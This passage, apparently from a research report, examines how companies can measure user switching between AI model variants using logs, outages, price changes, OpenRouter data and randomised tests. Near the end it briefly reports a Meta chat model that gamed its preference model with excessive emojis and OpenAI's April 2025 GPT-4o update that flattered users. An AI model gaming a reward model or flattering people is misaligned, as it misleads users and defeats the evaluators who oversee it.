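*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how far replay goes wrong when the model changes partway through a task. The test used AI agents that fixed software issues, running on either a small or a larger open-weight model. The study stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the agent's environment, and continued once with the other model and once with the same one as a control. The experiment took about 900 runs.

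Switching models changed 61% to 94% of the later actions, measured by how much the two action sequences differed. After an early switch, only 3% of the states in the original log were still valid when the larger model took over, and 8% when the smaller one did. After a late switch, the figures were 34% and 39%. Some of the change was noise, because the small model often failed to repeat its own run, but switching added further change in every comparison.

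Gonuguntla also used the logs to predict whether the switched runs would succeed. The predictions were correct at least 97% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. In the five cases where either the prediction or the real outcome was a success, the prediction was always wrong. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases are very few, and both models were much weaker than current commercial agents, solving at most 3% of the tasks. So the evidence that replay picks the wrong model is weaker than the evidence that replayed states stop being valid. Gonuguntla accepts replay for single questions, where the prompt doesn't depend on the router's choice.

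Weighting also works poorly for long conversations when the router picks a variant for each message, because the propensities multiply. If the router picks Deep at random for half of all messages, only about one ten-message conversation in 1,024 will use Deep throughout, and each of those needs a weight of 1,024. If the router instead picks a variant at random once, at the start of each conversation, and keeps to it, about half of the conversations will use Deep throughout, and each needs a weight of only two.

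## Natural experiments from releases, prices, limits and outages

If a router chooses variants without any randomness, reweighting its log cannot show what users would have done with another variant. But sometimes a server failure, a price rise or a new model changes the options people have. If users' tastes are the same before and after the event, the change in their behaviour shows where they go when an option disappears or becomes more expensive. Economists call such events natural experiments because they resemble experiments that nobody designed. They are useful only if their causes are unrelated to what users wanted at the time, which is often doubtful for chat services.

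### The diversion ratio

The diversion ratio is the share of a withdrawn or dearer product's users who move to a given alternative. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, calculate it by dividing what the alternative gained by what the product lost:

diversion from j to k = (rise in k's users) / (fall in j's users)

Suppose that on a normal day 1,000 people use a variant called Deep, 4,000 use Fast and 500 use Light. A fault takes Deep offline for a day, and Fast's users rise to 4,600 and Light's to 550. The diversion ratio from Deep is 60% (600/1,000) to Fast and 5% (50/1,000) to Light. The other 35% of Deep's users switch to another company's service, wait, or go without. The vending-machine model described earlier assumes that displaced users spread in proportion to each option's popularity, so it would predict eight people moving to Fast for each one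 moving to Light, but the actual ratio is twelve to one.

Deep's diversion ratios depend on which users give it up. Suppose 200 of its users are casual and 800 are devoted. If the company retired Deep, 180 of the casual users would move to Fast and 20 would leave the service. Of the devoted users, 420 would move to Fast, 50 to Light, and 330 would leave. If the company instead charged a small fee for Deep and only the casual users gave it up, diversion to Fast would be 90%, and the other 10% would leave the service. An executive who applied that 10% to a full retirement would expect to lose 100 users, but the company would lose 350.

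Conlon and Mortimer show that this is a general problem. A price rise measures diversion among the people who leave at that price, while a withdrawal measures it among everyone who used the product. The gap can also go the other way. In a standard dataset on car sales, estimates based on removing a car model were around 30% too low for the number of buyers who would leave the market after a small price rise.

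In July 2026, Claude Pro subscribers began having to pay separately for Fable 5, a price change of this kind. Anthropic could use its logs to count how many of the subscribers who stopped using Fable moved to Opus, but not to determine what those who kept paying would do if Fable disappeared.

Changes in quality can also reveal diversion. In early 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened the thinking time of ChatGPT's Extended setting. The change probably had nothing to do with demand, so the number of people who switched to another setting before OpenAI reversed it would be good evidence of how much they valued the extra thinking. That number would miss anyone who didn't notice the change.

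Conlon and Mortimer's formula works only for events that change the appeal of one product and no others. The release of a new model on the same day as a higher message limit does not meet this condition, and neither did the GPT-5 launch.

### Model releases on OpenRouter

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's or Claude's logs, so most public research on switching between models uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that publishes how many tokens (short pieces of words) each model processes. Developers can change models by editing one line of code, so a better or cheaper model can gain users quickly.

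Fradkin (2025) used these figures in *Demand for LLMs* to describe how demand responds to new models. New models gained users fast and levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly took usage from existing models, while others mainly brought in new use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) replaced that analysis with a larger one in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. For each of six successful releases, they plotted the daily tokens of the new model and the five most popular existing ones from 20 days before the launch to 20 days after.

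| New model | What happened to the others |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much as the new model gained, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely moved |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained but kept many users |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear loser, and total use grew along with the new model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little or no visible loss |
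| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing, with no sudden break at the launch |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No immediate loss |

The Sonnet launches suggest that developers saw each new Sonnet as a replacement for the last one and had little interest in other companies' models at the time. When a company offers several variants, a new one may therefore succeed by drawing users from its own older one. The Gemini Flash launches seem more to have created new demand, from people with tasks that were not worth doing until a fast, cheap model was available.

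Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal test would give some randomly chosen users access to the new model and withhold it from others. Without that, their two main assumptions are that nothing else affected the market at the same time, such as a large new customer joining OpenRouter in launch week, and that the launch did not automatically move people off an older model that was being withdrawn. The Sonnet results depend heavily on the second assumption, because an automatic move would look the same as the near one-for-one swap between Sonnet models. The continued use of Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 arrived shows that at least some developers had a choice and stayed.

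The official release may also be the wrong date to measure from. Google had offered a free, capacity-limited version of Gemini 2.0 Flash since December 2024, two months earlier. Some users may have switched to it from other models before the 20-day window opened, so some of what looks like new demand in February may be earlier switching. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a rate-limited trial version about ten days before its full launch.

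### When there are no quiet weeks

An event study compares the weeks around an event with weeks when nothing happened, but AI companies now release models so often that there are few such weeks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly figures from 437 copies of its public pages that the Internet Archive saved between November 2023 and October 2026. An existing model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after another company released a comparable or better model. It also fell by about 21% on average in four-week periods with no comparable release nearby, so the 23% fall is not strong evidence that the new model took customers. There were only 310 periods without a comparable release nearby, compared with 9,306 cases of a model facing a rival's launch.

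Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing event weeks with quiet weeks can't show that rivals caused the decline. They instead use the choice model from the vending-machine example, in which an AI model's share is its attraction divided by the total attraction of everything on offer. They assume that attraction stays constant for AI models that are at least 26 weeks old and whose prices haven't changed. If the combined share of these old models falls from 10% to 8% in a week, total attraction must have grown by a quarter. A model whose share falls from 20% to 16% in the same week has therefore kept the same attraction, while one that falls from 20% to 12% has become a quarter less attractive. Finally, they work out which models' gains account for the growth in the total.

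They applied this to 28 leading models that were still on sale a year after launch. Between the fourth and fifty-second weeks, the median model's share of tokens fell by 91%. Newer models from other companies accounted for 84% of the average decline, and the company's own newer models for 14%. If a company's models are closer substitutes for one another than for rivals' models, as the Sonnet launches suggest, its own newer models account for about a third. The result also depends on which old models serve as the fixed point. The portion of the decline attributed to rivals stays between 76% and 90% when the minimum age for those old models is 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% at 52 weeks.

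These figures seem to conflict with the Sonnet launches, where the losses went to the same company's newer model. The difference probably comes mostly from the length of time measured. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Over a full year, most models face dozens of rival launches and only a few from their own company.

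The median model's revenue fell by only 8% over the same 48 weeks, because total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold. Most of the 91% fall in share reflects new spending that went to other models, so it doesn't mean that 91% of a model's customers left. A company deciding whether to withdraw a variant should consider how many people still use it as well as its share.

Loyalty also differs by task. A leading model's share of use takes about nine weeks to halve in programming and about seven months in role-play, while in translation it did not fall during the first year. A single decline rate across all tasks would mostly reflect programming, which accounts for half of OpenRouter's classified traffic.

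### How much price matters

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. Estimating it requires prices that change, and AI companies seldom change the price of a model after launch. Demirer and colleagues therefore study open-weight models, which many companies can host and sell at different prices. They track the daily tokens of each host of each model. When they hold constant the model's popularity that day and the host's usual popularity for that model, a 1% higher price is associated with 1.11% fewer tokens. Holding only the model and the date constant gives 1.08%. Without any adjustment for the model, the figure is 0.55%, presumably because better models cost more and attract more use.

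These estimates describe switching between hosts of the same model, which may not run it identically. Users would probably react much less if every host raised its price at once, since they couldn't get that model cheaper elsewhere. The estimates may not describe users' choices at all, because developers can let OpenRouter pick the host, and its algorithm favours cheaper ones. When a host cuts its price, some of the extra traffic comes from this algorithm.

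In the student thesis *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) found that changes over time in a model's own price made up only about 0.02% of the variation in prices between August 2025 and February 2026. Because individual models' prices moved so little, Lisk combined each company's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and estimated an elasticity of about −0.78 for a typical group. A group's average price also falls when its customers move to a cheaper model within it, so users' choices cause part of the price variation. Lisk tried to remove this effect by using only the part of the price change that can be predicted from the line-up of competing products.

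The estimate also depends on Lisk's guess that people who could have used OpenRouter but didn't accounted for as many tokens as actual users. If they accounted for half as many, the elasticity would be −1.10. The result on which models people switch to held up better. When one group's price rises, demand for other groups of the same type, open-weight or proprietary, responds about 15 times as strongly as demand for groups of the other type (uncertainty range about 10 to 49). People who leave an expensive proprietary model mostly go to another proprietary model.

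Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate price sensitivity by using the launch of DeepSeek's very cheap V3 and R1 models around January 2025 as a price shock. They got similar answers when they ran the same calculation on every other eight-week window in their data. The launch had barely changed other companies' prices, so the calculation reflected long-standing price differences between models. Their estimate for the median model is about −0.7. They regard it as a comparison between expensive and cheap models, which could understate price sensitivity if expensive models have advantages that the data don't record.

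The evidence on loyalty to one model is also limited. Using records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in a given month. The share using several rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to one model. They think firms were mostly trying out alternatives. Firms may also stay with the model they first built their software around because testing a replacement takes work. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm that also used Claude elsewhere could still be counted as using one model.

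The 2026 journal version of the paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data. Its abstract omits the price elasticities and the loyalty result from the main findings, and the working paper called the elasticities preliminary. Neither result is firm enough to guide decisions about prices or model retirements.

### How far OpenRouter's users differ

Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its direct customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch, and its figures exclude chats in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps. Zhang and colleagues expect an old model to lose traffic at least as fast in those apps as on OpenRouter, because companies usually change the default when they release a new model. They expect a slower decline in large firms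 that have tested their software with a particular model. A faster decline in the apps would be weak evidence of user preference, since the company moves the users itself.

Even on OpenRouter, the person reading the answer often didn't choose the model. The developer of a writing app, for example, picks a default model that thousands of people may use without knowing its name. If the developer changes the default, all of those people's usage moves in a day. Zhang and colleagues found that models lose share within individual apps, and not because one app replaces another. This is equally consistent with developers changing their defaults and with users picking new models from a menu.

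Fallback lists also produce usage that nobody chose at the time. If a developer tells OpenRouter to use GPT when Claude is down, that app's diversion ratio from Claude to GPT during an outage will be nearly 100%. This ratio reflects the developer's fallback setting, and the app's users may have preferred Gemini.

Free versions complicate the counts further because their usage depends on how many requests the host allows, and the limits are usually strict. Demirer and colleagues exclude free requests where appropriate and warn that some errors may remain. Zhang and colleagues treat each free version as a separate product. Companies also test models on OpenRouter under invented names before launch. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was listed as "Optimus Alpha", for example, so developers who tried it appear in the data as users of a different model.

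### Outages as empty shelves

An outage or usage limit makes recorded use lower than demand, just as an empty shelf lowers a shop's sales. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that the record gives only a lower bound on demand. Airlines and retailers have dealt with it for decades. Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff (2012), in *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data*, use "spilled demand" for demand from customers who couldn't get their first choice, and "recaptured demand" for the part of it that goes to another of the seller's products. Earlier studies they cite found that airlines recapture 15% to 55% of these customers and retailers about 45%.

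A common correction for limited availability is to scale up the observed demand. If an airline sold a certain fare for only 10 days in a 30-day month and took 20 bookings, it estimates demand at 20 × 30/10 = 60. Vulcano and colleagues point out that some of the 20 may have wanted another fare that was closed. The airline would then count those people twice, once as demand for the fare they wanted and again as demand for the one they bought.

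A chat service can make the same mistake. Suppose Deep works on 20 days of a month and fails on 10, while Fast works throughout. On normal days 500 people use Deep and 300 use Fast, and when Deep is down 480 use Fast. The log contains 10,000 user-days for Deep and 10,800 for Fast, so Fast looks more popular. Scaling Deep up to 30 days correctly gives 15,000, but Fast's total should also be reduced to 9,000, its demand when both variants work, because 1,800 of its user-days came from people who wanted Deep.

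Vulcano and colleagues' method estimates what customers would have chosen first if everything had been available. It uses the attraction scores of the vending-machine model and needs data on when each option was available. The procedure starts with guessed scores and uses them to estimate how many of Fast's users on an outage day had wanted Deep, and how many people gave up. It then recalculates the scores from those estimates and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

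The log alone doesn't show how many people gave up. In the example, it is consistent with 1,333 potential users every day, of whom 320 gave up on an outage day. It is equally consistent with 1,067 potential users on normal days and 907 on outage days, of whom 200 gave up. To choose between these accounts, the company needs an outside estimate of its market share on normal days, which is 60% in the first account and 75% in the second. A large platform may have a rough idea of its share of chatbot users, but its share of the people who wanted a chatbot on a particular afternoon is harder to know.

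Conlon and Mortimer (2008), in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, tested a similar correction on a year of data from 54 vending machines that reported their stock every four hours. Ignoring empty slots generally makes products look like closer substitutes than they are. The correction raised the estimated profit lost to empty slots by 8% to 12%. They also warn against discarding the periods when something sold out, because those periods are the busy ones and the remaining data would understate demand.

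### ChatGPT's limits and failures in 2026

On June 1, 2026, limited capacity made ChatGPT less available to free users, according to OpenAI's status page notice *Decreased ChatGPT availability for Free users* (2026). Success rates returned to normal half an hour after OpenAI identified the problem, and it closed the incident about half an hour later. Free users' recorded use that afternoon was probably below their demand, but the gap is hard to estimate. Someone who couldn't get an answer might have asked Gemini, in which case ChatGPT lost the request, or come back in the evening. Conlon and Mortimer leave delayed purchases out of their model unless the data record them. OpenAI could allow for delayed requests by adding up use over the whole day.

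Outsiders can't make even a rough correction for a single variant. OpenAI's status page gives availability as one average over all plans, models and types of error, with a note that individual customers' experience may differ. A researcher can't tell from that average when GPT-5.6 Luna was down for free users.

Releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, allows a better comparison. Suppose reasoning's share of messages rises from 20% to 35% over two weeks in the accounts that get the new model first, and from 12% to 15% in accounts still waiting for it. The early accounts would probably have gained about 3 points anyway, so the estimated effect is 12 points. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the new model. That is reasonable if the company picked the early accounts arbitrarily, but doubtful if people on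 the most expensive plan came first, because their use may already have been growing faster. People who expect the model soon may also hold back difficult questions until it arrives.

Limits censor each user's demand separately. Suppose 1,000 free users have a limit of 10 messages a day. If 800 of them send an average of four messages and the other 200 reach the limit, the log shows 5,200 messages. If those 200 would have sent 25 each without the limit, total demand is 8,200 messages, and the log captures only 63% of it. In the log, someone who wanted to send 11 messages looks the same as someone who wanted to send 100. When OpenAI removed its limits on free text chats in 2026, it could observe this hidden demand for the first time. Part of any increase probably came from people who had stayed under the limit by saving their messages for important questions. If a smaller model had been answering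 once people reached the limit, its share would also fall after the change, even though users' preferences hadn't changed.

The limit on GPT-6.2 changed for a different reason, when OpenAI corrected how it metered the model's use. If a meter counts too much usage for each message, users run out of their allowance early, so correcting it works like a price cut, while a correction in the other direction works like a price rise. The model's answers stay the same either way, so a shift in use between GPT-6.2 and other variants would show how sensitive people are to the allowance. But some users may have changed their habits because of news about the error, or because of an allowance reset, which companies often give everyone when they fix such an error.

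### Why outages are rarely random

Conlon and Mortimer treat empty slots in a vending machine as close to random, because they depend on the order in which customers happen to arrive. But a chatbot's capacity failures are most likely when demand is highest, so comparing those periods with ordinary hours can give absurd results.

In an average hour, say, 1,000 people use Deep and 2,000 use Fast. In a normal Monday-morning rush, 1,500 use Deep and 3,000 use Fast. One Monday, Deep fails during the rush and 3,600 people use Fast. Compared with the average hour, Fast has gained 1,600 users and Deep has lost 1,000, so the diversion ratio is an impossible 160%. Compared with a normal Monday rush, it is 600/1,500, or 40%. But Deep may have failed because this Monday was unusually busy. If demand was 10% above normal, Fast would have had 3,300 users anyway and Deep 1,650, so the true ratio is 300/1,650,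 or about 18%.

People who use a chatbot in the Monday rush may also differ from those who use it late at night. Office workers with a deadline may accept any variant that works, while someone writing a story in the evening might rather wait for Deep. A diversion ratio from a peak-time outage describes the people who use the chatbot at peak times.

Failures at busy times can also affect the alternatives. If Deep and Fast share computing capacity, Fast may slow down just as Deep's users arrive, and some of them will give up. That would make Fast look like a poorer substitute than it is when it runs normally. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts on OpenRouter tended to respond more slowly when they processed more tokens, though the effect in their preferred estimate was small and uncertain. Usage limits have a similar problem when a company tightens them because capacity is short, as Google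 said it might.

Faults unrelated to load, such as a bad software update at a quiet hour, are more useful. A company can find these in its incident records and compare the affected accounts with others at the same moment. It can also remove products on purpose. *Effects of Product Availability* reports on experiments in which the best-selling products were taken out of vending machines and many customers switched to alternatives.

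### Studies of chatbot outages and bans

Finance researchers have used chatbot outages as natural experiments, but to study trading rather than user preference. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines the stock market during ChatGPT outages. According to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. If demand for ChatGPT peaks during busy trading hours and outages are more common then, comparing them with an average period would understate the effect. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and measures how stocks react to news. To measure how users switch between chatbots, a researcher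 would need an outage at one of the three while the others are working, but stock prices don't show which chatbot investors turned to.

Government bans avoid the problem of peak demand because regulators don't impose them in response to busy servers. Italy unexpectedly banned ChatGPT for a time. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts. So at least some of them did not replace ChatGPT with another AI tool.

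*Beyond Code* (2025) studied software developers during a national ban on ChatGPT. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced developers showed no significant change. A platform that withdrew a variant and looked only at its average user could miss a loss like this. Comparing the weeks before and after an outage can also mislead, because productivity may not have recovered yet.

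## Randomised experiments inside the product

An outage or a price change is good evidence only if its cause has nothing to do with demand, and analysts often can't be sure of that. A company can remove the doubt with an A/B test, in which it makes the change itself for users it picks at random. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, even in things the log doesn't record, such as patience. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, based on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, that large platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year. The company can learn different things about users depending on what it randomises.

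### Variants, defaults, menus and routers

The most direct design randomises which variant answers. It estimates E[Y(a)], the average result if variant a handled everything, without any correction. The company can randomise by message, conversation or user. Randomising by message gives many trials but captures only immediate reactions, because if someone gets both variants on Monday, the company can't tell which one brought them back on Tuesday. To measure retention, the share of users still using the service some weeks later, the company has to keep each user on one variant for the whole test.

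Some users will switch away from the variant they were assigned, and the company should still count them in their original group. In the earlier example, Deep satisfies 80% of patient users and 40% of hurried ones on hard requests, so it would satisfy 60% of a random group of 1,000, half of them patient. If 200 of the hurried users switch to Fast and the analyst drops them, Deep's rate among the remaining 800 rises to 65%. Keeping them in the group measures the effect of offering Deep, including the effect of some people switching because they won't wait for it.

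The company can also randomise the default and let users switch models from the menu, as researchers have done with web search engines. Suppose 10% of users end up on Deep when Fast is the default, and 70% do when Deep is the default. If nobody deliberately picks the opposite of the default, 10% of users choose Deep either way, 30% choose Fast either way, and 60% use whatever they get. So a quarter of the people who choose for themselves choose Deep, although its usage share is 10% or 70% depending on the default. The test doesn't show whether the 60% have no preference or never noticed the menu.

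Showing the menu to a random sample of people who don't normally have it measures a conditional choice share directly. In January 2026, OpenAI could have offered GPT-4o to 100,000 randomly chosen free users. If 1,500 of them had picked it on a typical day, the rate among free users would have been 1.5%, with a margin of error under 0.1 percentage points. This estimate would not have required guessing how many users pay. The company would need to exclude data from the first few days, when people click on a new menu out of curiosity.

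To measure the effect of a router as a whole, a company needs a holdout, a random group that stays off the router for months while everyone else uses it. A holdout would separate the GPT-5 router's reported effect on daily users from everything else that changed in autumn 2025. It has to be fairly large because a router's effect on retention is probably small. If 60% of users normally stay, the company needs about 150,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of half a percentage point. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. A harder problem is that the company will keep updating the router during the test, so the result describes a series of routers and may not apply to the latest one.

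### A permanent random slice

The random share of requests that keeps a router from getting stuck also lets a company measure its variants continuously. If a service gets 100,000 requests a day and sets aside 1%, it has 1,000 trials a day. For a variant that satisfies 60% of users, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155

or about 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be within 3 points of the truth. Precision depends on the number of trials, so a service with 100 million requests a day could match it by setting aside 0.001% of them.

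Comparing two variants takes more data. If the 1,000 trials are split equally between Fast and Deep, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. With one day's data, the company would detect a true 5-point gap only about a third of the time. After ten days the standard error is 1 point. These figures assume the company learns the result of every trial. If only 5% of users leave a rating, a day's 1,000 trials produce 50 ratings and a standard error of about 7 points, and the people who leave ratings may not be typical.

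The company also has to log each model's probability of getting each request, so that it can use propensity weighting on the whole log. Suppose its router always sends a certain kind of request to Fast, except that 1% of the time a coin flip chooses the model instead. Fast then gets such a request with probability 99.5% and Deep with probability 0.5%, and the company records both numbers.

The company can also use the randomly assigned requests to test a router it hasn't launched. The analyst takes the 1,000 requests assigned by coin flip, keeps those where the coin picked the same variant as the new router would have, and averages their results. With two variants, about 500 requests remain. This is a fair test for single questions, and for long conversations if the company flips the coin only once, at the start.

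### Invitations

When a company can't assign a variant, or doesn't want to override subscribers who have picked a model, it can use an encouragement design. It randomly chooses which users to invite to try the variant and leaves the choice to them. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes an example from Facebook that tests whether people use the site more when they get more comments. Facebook can't make anyone comment, so the design randomly varies how many of a user's friends see a collapsed comment box.

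Suppose a chat service invites a random half of its users to try Deep. Of the invited users, 30% use it, compared with 10% of the rest. A month later, 52% of the invited users and 50% of the others are still using the service. In every 100 users, 10 would therefore have used Deep anyway, 70 wouldn't use it even if invited, and 20 use it only because of the invitation. If the invitation affects retention only by getting people to use Deep, the two extra users who stayed must come from those 20:

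effect on users moved by the invitation = (52 − 50) / (30 − 10) = 2/20 = 10 percentage points

Comparing Deep's users directly with everyone else would confound Deep's effect with differences between people who choose it and people who don't. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) explains that a randomised invitation solves this problem, provided it affects the result only through the user's choice of variant. The invitation might also remind people that the service exists. If the reminder alone kept one extra user in every 100, only one other could be attributed to Deep, and the estimated effect would fall from 10 points to 5. The company can reduce this risk by sending the other half a similar message about something unrelated.

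The calculation also assumes that nobody avoids Deep because of the invitation. Even if both assumptions hold, the result is imprecise, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies the chance error by five. With 10,000 users in each half, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The estimate covers only the 20% of users who used Deep because of the invitation, and the 70% who ignored it might like Deep less.

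### Groups that share computers

All these designs assume that one group's treatment doesn't affect another group's results. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it is likely when variants run on the same computers.

Netflix encountered the problem when it tested a cap on the data rate of its videos. The cap was meant to relieve congested networks, but in an ordinary A/B test the capped videos downloaded 5% more slowly than the others. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* that capped and uncapped videos travelled over the same links, so the capacity the cap freed helped both groups and comparing them didn't reveal the benefit.

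Netflix happened to have two very similar congested links to one internet provider. The researchers capped 95% of the traffic on one and 5% on the other for five days. Comparing the two links showed that the cap raised download speeds by 12%, but comparing capped and uncapped videos within each link still showed a 5% fall.

Spang and colleagues write the difference between the two comparisons in this way. Let p be the share of users who get the new version, μT(p) their average result, and μC(p) the average result of everyone else. Then

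an A/B test measures μT(p) − μC(p)

a full launch changes results by μT(1) − μC(0)

For chat, the bias could favour the new variant. Suppose that in a test, 5% of users get Deep and 66% of them are satisfied, compared with 60% of the users who get Fast. When the company launches Deep for everyone, the servers slow down and satisfaction falls to 57%, which is 3 points lower than with Fast, even though the test showed a gain of 6 points.

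Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured this kind of slowdown on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, running on a single graphics processor. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56, the average wait for an answer in thinking mode rose from 39 to 87 seconds. The share of thinking answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

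The type of request mattered much less to users of the fast mode. When Barazandeh and colleagues switched 42 of the background requests from fast to thinking, keeping the total at 56, fast answers were delayed by only 0.15 seconds. Thinking users might therefore mainly slow one another down. If so, the fast group is still a fair comparison, but a small test overstates how well thinking will work at full scale. A commercial service that spreads its load over many machines could behave differently.

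A company can reduce interference by giving each group its own servers in proportion to its size, so that 5% of users get 5% of the capacity. It can also use a switchback, which alternates the entire system between two versions at random intervals. For example, nearly everyone might get the new router on Monday and the old one on Tuesday. Spang and colleagues used their data from the two links to simulate a switchback that changed every day, and its estimate was close to the true effect of the cap. A before-and-after comparison was wrong about download speeds because it didn't separate the effect of the cap from that of the weekend.

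One drawback of switchbacks is that each interval counts as roughly one data point, however many people use the service, because everyone in it shares the same news, weather and server faults. If satisfaction normally varies by 2 points from day to day, a two-week switchback has a standard error of about 1.1 points, even with millions of requests.

The other is carryover, when one interval affects the next. For example, conversations that started with the old router on Monday evening may continue on Tuesday. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that if the analyst ignores carryover, running the experiment eight times as long at best halves the error. It studies discarding the data from just after each switch as a remedy. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao propose a series of tests to find out how long the carryover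 lasts.

Longer intervals reduce carryover but provide fewer data points. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong and Chin, 2024) used past data to set the intervals for a ride-sharing company, and its design had a mean squared error 33% lower than the company's usual one. For a chat service, a switchback suits outcomes that appear within minutes, such as whether people give up waiting. It can't measure retention, because every user gets both versions.

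### Novelty and habit

Most A/B tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement at their workshop that short and long tests usually point in the same direction. In 200 Netflix tests, the two-week decision would have matched the two-month decision 95% of the time. The size of an effect is less stable. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5% as the novelty wore off.

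Effects can also build slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media platform changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If a router's effect approached its final size exponentially at that rate, a seven-day test would capture about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

The most worrying cases for chat are those where an effect reverses over time, because several of them involve quality. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead demoted videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group. A chat variant that is quick and pleasant but often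 wrong could also raise use at first and lower it later, since people may need months to notice the mistakes.

Habits are another reason to run long tests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that people who tried more kinds of requests early on kept using the service longer. Early variety may form a habit, or curious people may both experiment more and stay longer. Randomising the variant that new users get in their first week would help show whether early experience matters.

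A random comparison group would also strengthen the test for habit described earlier, in which a company stops serving a variant automatically and checks who still asks for it months later.

### Published tests of chatbots

Meta has published an unusually detailed record of such tests in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive models for the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each new model for seven days on randomly chosen users, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. It reported "breadth", based on how regularly people used the characters, and "depth", the amount of use among people who used them at all.

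Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch improved both breadth and depth. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, from version 14. The eighth model, version 12, raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, although a model trained to predict preferences from user conversations had scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Version 12 had learned to produce replies that the preference model scored highly, partly by using too many emojis. The experiment on real users revealed this problem, which the preference model's scores had not shown.

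The depth figures can be misleading because each group's average covers only the people who engaged, and a new model can change who engages. Suppose 50 of 100 users chat, sending 20 messages each. With a better model, ten more of the 100 chat, sending five messages each. Depth falls from 20 messages to 17.5, even though nobody sends fewer messages and the total rises by 5%. Dividing all the messages by all 100 users avoids the problem.

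More use isn't always a good sign, either. *MATRI* (2026) randomly assigned users of a maternal health assistant to one of two versions. One looked up passages before answering, and the other was built around classifying what the user wanted. Over 14 days, the first version had 5% more active users and 56% more substantive messages. Mothers may have found it more useful, or they may have needed more messages to get an answer. Sigerson and colleagues recount that when Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches, and only gradually lost confidence and came back less.

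*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of nutrition chatbots that measured both use and mood. People given the version with the most language-model features used it on significantly more days than people given the basic version, but the two groups' mood scores didn't differ significantly. Use declined over the weeks in every group, so a one-week test would have overstated longer-term use of every version.

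### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of an A/B test on a chat model involved the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it began restoring an earlier version the next day.

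OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that had passed its tests. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and chose to trust the users' response.

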